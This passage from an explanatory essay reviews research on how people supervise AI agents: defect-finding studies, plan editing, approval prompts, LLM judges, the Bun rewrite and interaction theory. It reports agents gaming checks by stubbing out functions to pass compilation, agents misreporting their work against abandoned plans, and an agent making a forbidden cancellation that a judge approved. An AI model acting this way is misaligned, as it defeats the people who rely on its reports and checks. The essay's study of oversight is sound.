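They rarely knew they had missed something. In 79 per cent of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught it. So people had some idea of when they had checked more carefully, but much less idea of whether they had checked enough. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of that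 difference must be time spent on repairs.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so using them every day may not teach people to notice this kind of mistake.

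After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the next round the success rate rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. About 92 per cent of participants did some extra checking in each round, but after the feedback their tests were better aimed and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

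Suspicion of this kind makes the figures hard to apply to ordinary work. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions contained an error, and people who discover this have good reason to be careful. But the tasks did not matter to the participants, and one admitted trying less hard for that reason. Success also depended heavily on how difficult the defects were. People fixed 75 per cent of those in the billing task and 8 per cent in another.

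A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, users will repeatedly stop looking for errors when an agent is usually right.

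### How developers review an agent's work

Developers describe similar habits in their own jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. Twelve worked for the same technology company, and the tasks they delegated were fairly small, so watching the agent was optional and reviewing its work afterwards was comparatively easy. Spot checks would cover much less of a task that runs for hours.

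*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, found that how closely developers check an agent's work depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One said that following it closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

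Checking less can be reasonable, because there is little point in delegating a job if reading the trace takes as long as doing it. The 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment gave similar reasons for checking less, such as low stakes or a long run of good results. One said they didn't look at much of what the agent did "unless it is not working". This rule works well for visible failures, but people who follow it have no reason to start looking for silent defects.

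Attention may also fade during a single task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as the work went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the finding is consistent with what larger groups say about themselves.

It can also be hard to follow an agent while it works, whether it explains its actions fully or briefly. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) had 14 people design an agent for a coffee chain's website and then run it. The agent clicked through the web page while describing its actions in a chat panel beside it. One participant set the agent to explain each action as fully as possible, but found when it ran that there was "way too much text". Another had it show only the names of its actions. When it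 opened one menu page after another looking for drinks with oat milk, this participant couldn't work out its strategy and so couldn't tell whether it was working properly.

A third participant found the agent's reasoning useful afterwards but struggled to follow it in real time. When the agent stopped on a page, the participant wondered, "Is it thinking about what to get?" It could equally have already chosen and been waiting for the page to load. As far as anyone reported, all three displays were accurate, but each left someone unable to judge what was happening.

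Liang and colleagues found that these participants, who were prototyping agents, wanted to see much more as designers than they thought a customer would. Only two had used an agent before. A person debugging an agent wants to know why it opened a page, while a customer mostly wants the right coffee. Commentary with too little detail for debugging can therefore still have too much for a customer.

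### Seeing a problem and stopping it

Error-finding studies usually ask people to judge finished work. Someone supervising an agent live also has to recognise a bad step in time to intervene. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent, with 48 participants and live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely the user was involved.

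The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve users' ability to intervene as much.

The frequency of an agent's harmful steps and the share that users stop need to be measured separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent takes a harmful step in 20 of 100 runs and users stop half of them, which leaves 10. A better strategy reduces the harmful steps to 10, and users again stop half, which leaves 5. The final harm is halved, although users are no better at catching mistakes. Counting only the final harm would wrongly credit the improvement to users' vigilance.

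No strategy scored best on all of the participants' own ratings. In interviews and comments, Chen and colleagues found that people needed to recognise when their judgement was needed, as well as have a way to intervene. The programmers with the silent defects had the same problem, since they could test anything but saw no reason to test what was broken.

Better feedback can help people find an agent's errors. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. A small window stayed in view, green while the agent was doing well, then yellow, orange and red as its errors accumulated. At red, the system paused the agent. When users returned to the spreadsheet, the system gave them a summary of what the agent had done, with a replay of the screen.

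With Sidekick, people did better on the two tasks combined than when they worked alone or got text updates in a chat or a small window. The improvement came from the spreadsheet task, where Sidekick reduced errors more than the text updates did, and their arithmetic didn't suffer. This is good evidence that people can supervise an agent while doing something else.

Unlike the green ticks in the other interface, Sidekick's colours came from a second AI model, which compared screenshots from before and after each action and judged whether the screen now showed what it should. The colours therefore depended on the state of the system and not only on the agent's account of it. Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick's features together, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the colours, the automatic pause or the summaries.

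The errors that Sidekick looked for were also fairly visible. Either the screen hadn't changed when it should have, or had changed in a way that didn't match the goal. If an agent had entered a plausible but wrong price for a two-year-old in the right cell, the window might well have stayed green.

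## What makes delegated work easier to check?

If the agent had shown its plan before looking up any prices, a parent could have caught the mistake over the two-year-old's ticket. The plan would have been to find the adult price, find the child price, add them up and multiply by four. A parent reading the second step might have added "and see whether under-3s pay". Adding that takes a few seconds, while correcting a finished answer requires first noticing that it is wrong.

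### Agreeing on a plan

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes how this works in the browser agent from the aquarium study. If a request is unclear, the agent asks about it. It then writes a plan as a list of ordinary sentences, which the user can edit directly or change by typing a comment. The agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible, but fewer people could read it.

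For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. The agent would have no reason to ask where to buy the charger, because the request wasn't ambiguous.

An editable plan shortens the semantic distance in the gulf of execution, because the user corrects a description instead of having to think of everything in advance. The user can also compare the result with the plan later. However, the user has to read and think before any work has been done.

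The main evidence that this helps comes from tests in which a language model simulated the user. When the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. But the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of tasks, which may explain much of the gain, rather than planning. The tests also can't show whether a person without a solution would recognise a bad plan.

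*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. About half could edit the agent's plans. Three of the six original plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers counted trust as well placed when someone trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one.

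On average, 50 or 51 per cent of these judgements were well placed, whether or not people could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six original plans would get the same score:

3 good plans trusted / 6 plans = 0.50

Most participants judged most plans to be good, including the flawed ones. Those who had no part in planning or execution judged 81 to 94 per cent of the good plans correctly, but only 10 to 21 per cent of the flawed ones.

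Letting people edit the agent's plan sometimes helped. One task called for two currency transactions, but the plan put both in a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, while 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it did. But editing lowered the average quality of good plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It also made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plans. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

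The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so current agents probably write better plans, but the remaining flaws may be no easier to see. A step containing two transactions looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent carries out steps.

A plan also can't cover everything the agent will find. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets scientists change the plan partway through. The plan sits in a shared document, where scientists assign each step to the agent or to themselves. After running some steps, they can rewrite later ones or run earlier ones again. In a lab study, 16 researchers found the agent easier to steer with this tool than with a chat assistant, and found the tool no harder to use. This is evidence of better control, but people still have to notice when the agent needs steering.

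A preview shows a particular action or its result before it takes effect. Magentic-UI animates the agent's next action in the browser, so the user can see where it is about to click. This shortens the articulatory distance, because the animation resembles the action, but it doesn't show what the click will do. A preview of the result, such as "family pass, $350, renews every year", would shorten the semantic distance too. The evidence that animation helps is slight. One of the 12 people who tried the system said its visual display made it easier to see when the agent was repeating itself.

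### Asking permission

Once the work has started, the agent can stop and ask before it does something consequential. Magentic-UI's developers sorted its actions into three groups by whether they can be undone. The agent goes ahead with actions that are always reversible, such as scrolling, and asks before those that never are, such as uploading a file. The third group is actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, which could open a menu or place an order. For these, a second language model decides whether the user needs to approve the action.

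A request for approval doesn't necessarily make the action easier to evaluate. If the agent asks, "May I click Continue?", the user has to know what the button does. The semantic distance is much shorter if the agent asks, "May I pay $350 for a family pass?", because it has named the purchase and the price.

Asking users to approve every action interrupts them often. Approving all 59 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's median coding session, at ten seconds each, would take nearly ten minutes, much of it spent on harmless steps such as opening a file. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026) warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without checking properly. They suggest letting routine steps through and asking more of the user when the agent is uncertain or meets something unexpected, for example by requiring a reason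 for the approval.

Magentic-UI's developers told the agent to ask for help only when its other attempts had failed. They chose this rule through informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone.

A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence that intervening during the work can help. In one task, the agent had a good plan for a trip to Japan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 6 per cent got a correct result when the agent worked alone, compared with 23 per cent when they could correct it along the way. This was the only one of the six tasks in which intervening made a significant difference.

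### Results that can be changed

An agent can also make its finished work easier to check by delivering something the user can edit. In Cocoa, if the agent produces a list of papers and misses an important one, the researcher can add it to steer the next steps. This restores inter-referential input and output, which an ordinary chat reply lacks.

The parents could get their answer as a small spreadsheet with one row per family member. They would see $20 beside the two-year-old and might wonder whether toddlers pay. If they changed it to zero, the total would update and day tickets would become cheaper than the pass.

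The spreadsheet narrows both gulfs. The parents can see what makes up the total without searching the trace, and correct it without explaining the mistake to the agent. But they still have to read the spreadsheet, and an out-of-date adult price would look no different from a current one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction.

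The best display also depends on the question, as it did with the water tank. The parents need only two totals to see which option is cheaper, but they need a row for each person to check that the agent counted everyone correctly, and the aquarium's price page to check that the prices are current. A complete trace might contain all of this information, but in the order the agent worked. Displays built around a task's requirements are a sensible alternative, although the one tested earlier made people faster but not clearly more accurate.

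### Splitting the job into checkable parts

All these remedies leave the checking to the user. Tomašev and colleagues propose handing more of it to machines through "contract-first decomposition", in which a person or agent may delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

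The aquarium question splits quite well into parts that can be checked separately. A program can check the addition, the multiplication and the comparison with the pass, and can match each person's age to a line in the price list. But all these checks can succeed even if the agent used weekday prices for a Sunday visit, so someone still has to check that the parts together give the family what they wanted.

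Tomašev and colleagues accept that writing these checks may take more work than simple, low-stakes tasks justify. They also note that some tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, depend on taste and need a person's judgement. They propose this approach without running an experiment, so they offer no evidence of how much everyday work people could divide this way.

Agents can also delegate to one another, which makes checking more complicated. If agent A gives a job to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C, A must check both B's own work and whether B properly verified C's. The user who gave A the job may see only A's report.

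### Judging the judge

When no exact test is available, developers can ask one agent to judge another. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for training computer-operating agents in which an evaluating agent inspects both the record of the work and the live workspace. If the task was to export a PDF with overdue invoices highlighted, the evaluator opens the PDF as part of its check. This is safer than relying on the first agent's account, but the user depends on the evaluator's judgement.

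Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how far to trust such judgements by running 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent could change an airline's or a shop's records. A language model judged each conversation from its transcript, while the benchmark compared the final records with the correct ones. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

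The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when asked twice about the same conversation, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. The benchmark passed 53.4 per cent of them, so a judge that passed every conversation without reading it would have agreed with the benchmark almost as often, and would also have been perfectly consistent.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. Eleven contained a change to the records that the agent should not have made, and 55 were entirely correct. Im gave several judges the full transcripts of these conversations, with and without the company's policy. The table includes a simple rule that used no language model and checked only whether the records had changed when they should have.

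| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule had an advantage. Im told the rule whether each task called for a change, and counted a change as forbidden only if the task didn't call for one, so the rule was bound to catch all 11. It missed 29 of a broader set of 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had wrongly handled the decision to change the records. In most of those 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

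The user therefore needs to know what kind of mistake a judge tends to make. GPT-4.1-mini would approve faulty work, while GPT-5.6 Sol, when given the policy, would send most of the good work back for review. A user could find out by testing the judge on cases with known answers, including deliberate errors. But someone has to decide the right answers, and that can be hard too. When Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had followed the policy in each conversation, they agreed on only 65 per cent of them at first, and on 74 per cent after clarifying their criteria.

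Im also tried automatic gates, which checked each change before the agent made it. They didn't significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes, and they sometimes blocked valid ones. One gate rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was in the shop's records, 950 characters into an entry, but the gate received only the first 800 characters.

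### A million lines in 11 days

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives an unusually detailed account of checking a very large delegated job. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner, who created it, used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.)

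The final change added 1,009,272 lines. At five seconds a line, reading them would take about 1,400 hours, so Sumner combined several kinds of check:

1. He began with a trial on three of the 1,448 files.
2. At least two other Claude agents reviewed each agent's code. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong.
3. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejected several kinds of memory error that had caused trouble in the Zig version. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
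4. Bun's existing tests ran on the new code. On Linux they made about 1.39 million individual checks, and the agents had to make them all pass without skipping or deleting any tests.
5. Sumner read much of the code beside the original, looked at whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

The agents got around one of these checks. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that don't do the functions' work. Sumner also noticed them writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. He spent much of the project fixing the process instead of correcting the code himself.

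The tests all passed, but the new version still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant something different. For example, Zig's "assert" runs the code inside it in every version of a program, while Rust's "debug_assert!" disappears from the version that users get, along with the code inside it. One such line added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it, so updating worked in the debugging version but sometimes failed in the released one.

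In another case, an agent left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, though apparently none of the tests did. Bun's team has since fixed all 19 regressions.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why anyone should trust tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code to check a million lines of unreviewed new code. Kelley has fallen out with Sumner and is not a neutral critic, and "unreviewed" ignores the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading. But the question is a good one, because the new version fixes 128 bugs that were still in the old one, even though Bun's team had run the tests after every change. Passing the tests was good evidence that the translation behaved like the original in the situations they covered, but it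 couldn't show that either version was free of bugs.

After adopting the new code, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. They also began continuously feeding automatically generated input to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 and lists what anyone else would need to repeat it, including a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Sumner also had a working program that defined the right behaviour, whereas someone who asks an agent to build something new has no original to compare it with.

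## What does the two-gulf model leave out?

Sumner knew what he wanted from his agents because the old version of Bun already did it. People who ask for something new often have a less clear idea of what they want, and some work it out only by looking at what they get. The two-gulf model fits these cases poorly because it starts from a goal.

### Navigators without a course

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known case against explaining action by plans that come before it. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that became a book in 1987, begins with a contrast borrowed from Thomas Gladwin's work on navigation. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off for an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the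 sound of water on the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

Suchman argued that all purposeful action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when there is a plan. People use plans to think about what they will do and to explain what they did, but a plan is too vague to determine what they do at each moment. Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it.

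She directed her criticism at researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence who treated plans as the source of action, not at the gulfs. But Norman's stages also run from a goal through an intention to a specified action, so her argument applies to the stages too.

The Trukese navigators are a weaker objection to Norman's model than they might seem, because they have a goal from the outset. They lack a planned course, which in Norman's terms means that they specify one small action at a time and evaluate it before choosing the next. Norman also allowed for stages that occur out of order and for operators who form a goal only after an alarm.

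Another of Suchman's arguments is harder to answer. She says that people often don't know in detail what state they want until they come across it, and then describe it as what they were after "all along". Norman's list of what a task involves contains part of a reply. He writes that evaluating an outcome "often leads to a new set of goals and intentions", so a goal can change from one cycle to the next.

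Suppose someone asks an agent to design a small garden that needs little work, and the design includes a pond. She had never considered a pond, but now she wants one. Norman can describe this as an evaluation that produced a new goal. It is less clear what has happened to the gulf of evaluation. The design may fail her original request, because ponds need looking after. It fits her new goal perfectly, but only because she took that goal from the design.

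The fit would be just as perfect if she had talked herself into the first thing she saw. The model can't distinguish this from discovering a real preference. Norman's operator doesn't have the same problem, because the operator knows before the alarm sounds what range the indicator should stay in. His allowance for event-driven activity therefore covers goals that an event sets off, but not standards that the result itself supplies. (Keeping the original request next to the design would at least show the gardener that she had changed her mind.)

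### Advice from random answers

People can also find more in a result than is there. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers seemed to conflict, they assumed the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.

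The students had good reason to expect advice from a counsellor, so the experiment doesn't show how often people misread a system that works properly. But it does show that people can feel they have interpreted something successfully when there was nothing to interpret. Similarly, someone who reads in a log that an agent opened the same page three times might assume it was being careful when it was stuck.

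Suchman also observed that people's later accounts of their actions leave out the improvisation and make it look as if they had followed a plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding agents did much the same when their reports matched plans they had abandoned.

### What the machine can't see

Both gulfs concern a person's difficulty in dealing with a machine, not the machine's difficulty in making sense of the person, which was the main subject of Suchman's research. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded second edition of her book, she recounts how Xerox advertised a large photocopier by promising that users only had to press a green button, and customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman persuaded her colleagues at the company's research centre to install one, and filmed scientists and engineers having trouble with it. She concluded that the users struggled because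 they were unfamiliar with this particular machine, not because they lacked technical ability.

Her colleagues tried to help by building an expert system that represented the user's goals and plans. But it could detect only actions that changed the copier's state, so it could not respond when a user stood puzzling over the wrong instruction.

Telling a machine everything relevant isn't possible either. In another of Garfinkel's exercises, students wrote down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he asked for, the more there was to write, and eventually they gave up. Suchman argues that writing down the background to a conversation creates more of it, because nobody has a finished list in their head. That is a reason to be wary of any count of the decisions a short request leaves open, including the 62 for a dashboard. Agents can still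 do well without a complete list, because they can guess much of the background, which the copier couldn't do.

*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as affecting both designers and their software, which in this study generates screens on demand. The designers can see the software's behaviour only through samples, and the software has access only to the intentions they have made explicit. With the researchers' tool, a designer corrects a generated screen, and the system learns from the difference between the two versions. In a blind rating, the twelve practitioners who tried it preferred screens from the systems they had corrected to screens from a strong alternative that relied on examples and written guidelines.

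So people's reactions to results can convey some of what they can't put into a request. But Lee and colleagues assume that the designer already has a judgement for the system to discover. Suchman's argument implies that some of that judgement forms while the designer is editing, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish judgement formed then from judgement the designer already had.

### Tools and the things they act on

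The lack of a definition for "object of interest" is part of a wider objection that the 1985 theory includes little about tools. Hutchins and colleagues compared using a device to using a language. In 2000, Michel Beaudouin-Lafon started instead from the observation that people usually act on things through tools. His model, instrumental interaction, puts an instrument between the user and the object of interest.

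A scrollbar is an instrument. When the user drags it, the scrollbar lights up and sends a command to the document, which then moves. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay, who restated the model in 2024, call the scrollbar's feedback a reaction and the document's a response. This distinction helps locate a fault. If the scrollbar lights up but the page stays still, the mouse is working and the problem occurs after the scrollbar receives the input.

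They describe instruments by three properties:

- Indirection is how far the instrument is from the object on the screen, and how long the object takes to respond.
- Integration is how many of the input device's independent movements the instrument uses. A mouse moves in two dimensions, and a scrollbar uses one of them.
- Compatibility is how closely the user's movement resembles the object's response. It is low for a scrollbar, because dragging it down moves the page up.

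Hutchins and colleagues could account for much of the new model in their own terms, since compatibility is close to articulatory distance and they had already asked for quick responses. They required an interface to be unobtrusive, but didn't examine what happens once somebody notices it, as when a tool stops working. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay give the example of a pencil, which a writer hardly notices until it needs sharpening. The pencil then becomes the object of interest, and the sharpener becomes the tool.

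The best defense of the theory is that both gulfs still apply if we treat the pencil as the system and a sharp point as the goal. This works as long as the user knows that the pencil is the problem.

The instrumental model has led to some good designs. StickyLines replaces the commands for aligning shapes with a magnetic guideline that the shapes stay attached to, and people worked up to 40 per cent faster with it. This is evidence for turning alignment commands into an object, but it doesn't show that the approach would work for every command.

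### The document, the plan or the agent?

Suppose a researcher has an agent revise a grant application. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay say that the object of interest changes with the activity. By their definition, the researcher has at least three objects of interest.

| Object of interest | When it matters | What the researcher changes | What the researcher needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application | The draft is ready to read | A paragraph | The text, with the changes marked |
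| The plan | The funder has cut the word limit | The remaining steps | What the agent has done, and what the next steps assume |
| The agent | It keeps inventing budget figures | Its standing instructions | What it has done across several jobs |

The application is the main object because it is closest to the goal. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay would probably call the other two "secondary objects of interest", their term for things like styles in a word processor, which people have to understand to work well on the document.

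Assessments tend to neglect these secondary objects. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use AI, found that standard tests leave out several skills needed to supervise agents, including recognising that new evidence has invalidated an approved plan and distinguishing an agent's claim to have finished from independent evidence that it has. Tests of agents have a similar limitation. Ma and colleagues point out that a run can count as complete even if the agent hid some of its actions from the user or left effects that the user had to undo.

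The agent becomes more important as an object of interest when somebody uses it repeatedly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that as automation grows, supervision shifts towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. A single document is then only a sample of what the agent does. If an agent invents a figure in one document out of 50, the chance that 30 documents in a row will be free of invented figures is

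0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Even if the researcher checked all 30 perfectly, they would probably miss the habit. Designers who judge a screen generator by its samples face the same risk.

Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay say that in instrumental interaction, acting on an instrument should have a visible, immediate effect on the object. An agent isn't an instrument in this sense, because it may turn one sentence into dozens of actions over several hours. They acknowledge that their model doesn't suit prompt-based interfaces, and expect people to combine prompts with graphical tools, as DirectGPT does. The model helps us ask what a supervisor is working on, but it doesn't explain how an agent should mediate the work.

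### The gulf of abstraction

The most recent objection comes from *Making Abstraction Concrete*, in which Min, Hollan and colleagues (May 2026) propose adding a third gulf. They argue that the original two deal only indirectly with how a system organises information. James Hollan also helped originate the theory and write the 1985 article.

An abstraction, in this sense, is a scheme that specifies what things there are and how they are related. It doesn't have to be vague or simple. A digital photo album has one scheme that arranges the photos by date or tag, and another that describes each photo as pixels. The user also has schemes in mind, and the gulf of abstraction is the mismatch between the user's schemes and the system's.

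To see how designers handle abstraction, Min and colleagues searched 11 journals and conferences for papers containing the word or a variant of it. They found 3,128 and kept the 457 that used abstraction to design an interactive system. They classified the techniques by what the system abstracts, how much detail it provides, what form the result takes, whether users can change it, how the interface presents it, and how the interface guides people through it.

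This is a useful catalogue but weaker evidence that the theory needs another gulf, because a search for papers about abstraction was bound to make abstraction look important. Min and colleagues also say that abstraction shapes all seven of Norman's stages, but the design purposes they found correspond to only four: action specification, execution, perception and interpretation.

Their most practical contribution is naming two kinds of mismatch. An overshoot occurs when the system works at a higher level than the user needs, as when a summary is so concise that the user has to go back to the source. An undershoot occurs when the system works at too low a level, so the user has to put the details together. Practice can also cause an undershoot, as when an illustrator becomes an expert and tires of making the individual brush strokes that suited a beginner.

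An agent's trace can fail in both ways. Suppose a club treasurer wants to know who still owes money, so she asks an agent to match 240 membership payments to a month's bank statement.

| What the agent shows | Mismatch | What the treasurer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Payments matched, with three problems fixed" | Overshoot | Search the log or the statement for names |
| A log of 900 actions | Undershoot | Read it and work out who has paid |
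| One line for each day, with the day's payments | Suitable length but wrong arrangement | Check every member against 30 lines |
| A list of members who still owe money | None | Read the list |

Making the daily list shorter or longer wouldn't help, because it is already the right length. Min and colleagues allow for this kind of mismatch by describing abstractions as a space rather than a ladder, since two summaries of the same length can organise a text differently. But their terms "overshoot" and "undershoot" only describe being too high or too low on a ladder, and none of their terms describes a summary that is the right length but organised the wrong way.

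The right level may also change from one minute to the next. If the treasurer sees her own name on the list, she will want the log entry for her payment.

### A moving target

People gradually learn how most software organises things. Min and colleagues argue that this is harder with language models, which can respond to a prompt at almost any level of abstraction, and not always the one the user needs. They describe the model's level of abstraction as a moving target. The treasurer might make the same request in March and April, and get a list of names the first time and a paragraph about overall progress the second.

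This plausibly explains why experience might help less with an agent than with a text editor. But the flexibility that makes an agent unpredictable also lets it adapt to the user. The treasurer can ask for one line per debtor every month, and if the agent complies, the format stops changing. A program with a fixed daily report couldn't adapt to her request.

Min and colleagues also suggest that a system could deliberately answer at the wrong level, for example by being far too wordy, so that users notice the mismatch and say what they want. This might work for a chat reply, but it's hard to recommend for a log that people already find too long to read.

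### Do the extra gulfs explain anything?

The gulf of abstraction looks a lot like semantic distance, and Min and colleagues say that semantic distance "corresponds to" it. Hutchins and colleagues placed semantic distance at the intention and evaluation stages, the same two stages that Min and colleagues move out of the old gulfs and into the new one.

The 1985 theory also covers overshoots and undershoots as two ways semantic distance can be long, though it doesn't name them. With an overshoot, the user can't say or find out what they want, while with an undershoot they can, but not concisely. The piano is an overshoot for someone who wants vibrato, and the Turing machine is an undershoot for almost everyone. Hutchins and colleagues also listed remedies that raise the level of an interface, such as higher-level languages and output that shows semantic concepts directly.

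The new terms are still a helpful refinement of the old concept, though they aren't evidence of a separate gulf. A designer can tell from "overshoot" whether to add or remove detail, but not from "the semantic distance is too long."

The gulfs of abstraction, envisioning, specification, process and validation bring the total to seven. A new gulf is worth adding if it predicts a difficulty that the older ones don't. The process gulf arguably meets this test, because it arises only when someone else chooses the steps, and in the 1985 theory the user chose them all. Most of the other additions are more detailed names for forming an intention or judging a result.

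The best argument for the gulf of abstraction is that a system's level of abstraction can keep changing. Practice helps the vi expert because "dw" keeps the same meaning, but it should help less when the level changes. Researchers could test this by having people predict how detailed each answer will be before they see it. Their predictions should soon become accurate with a tool that always answers at one level, but improve more slowly, or not at all, with a language model. Min and colleagues didn't run such a test. They supported their model by using it to redescribe existing systems and theories, most of which the older vocabulary could describe too.
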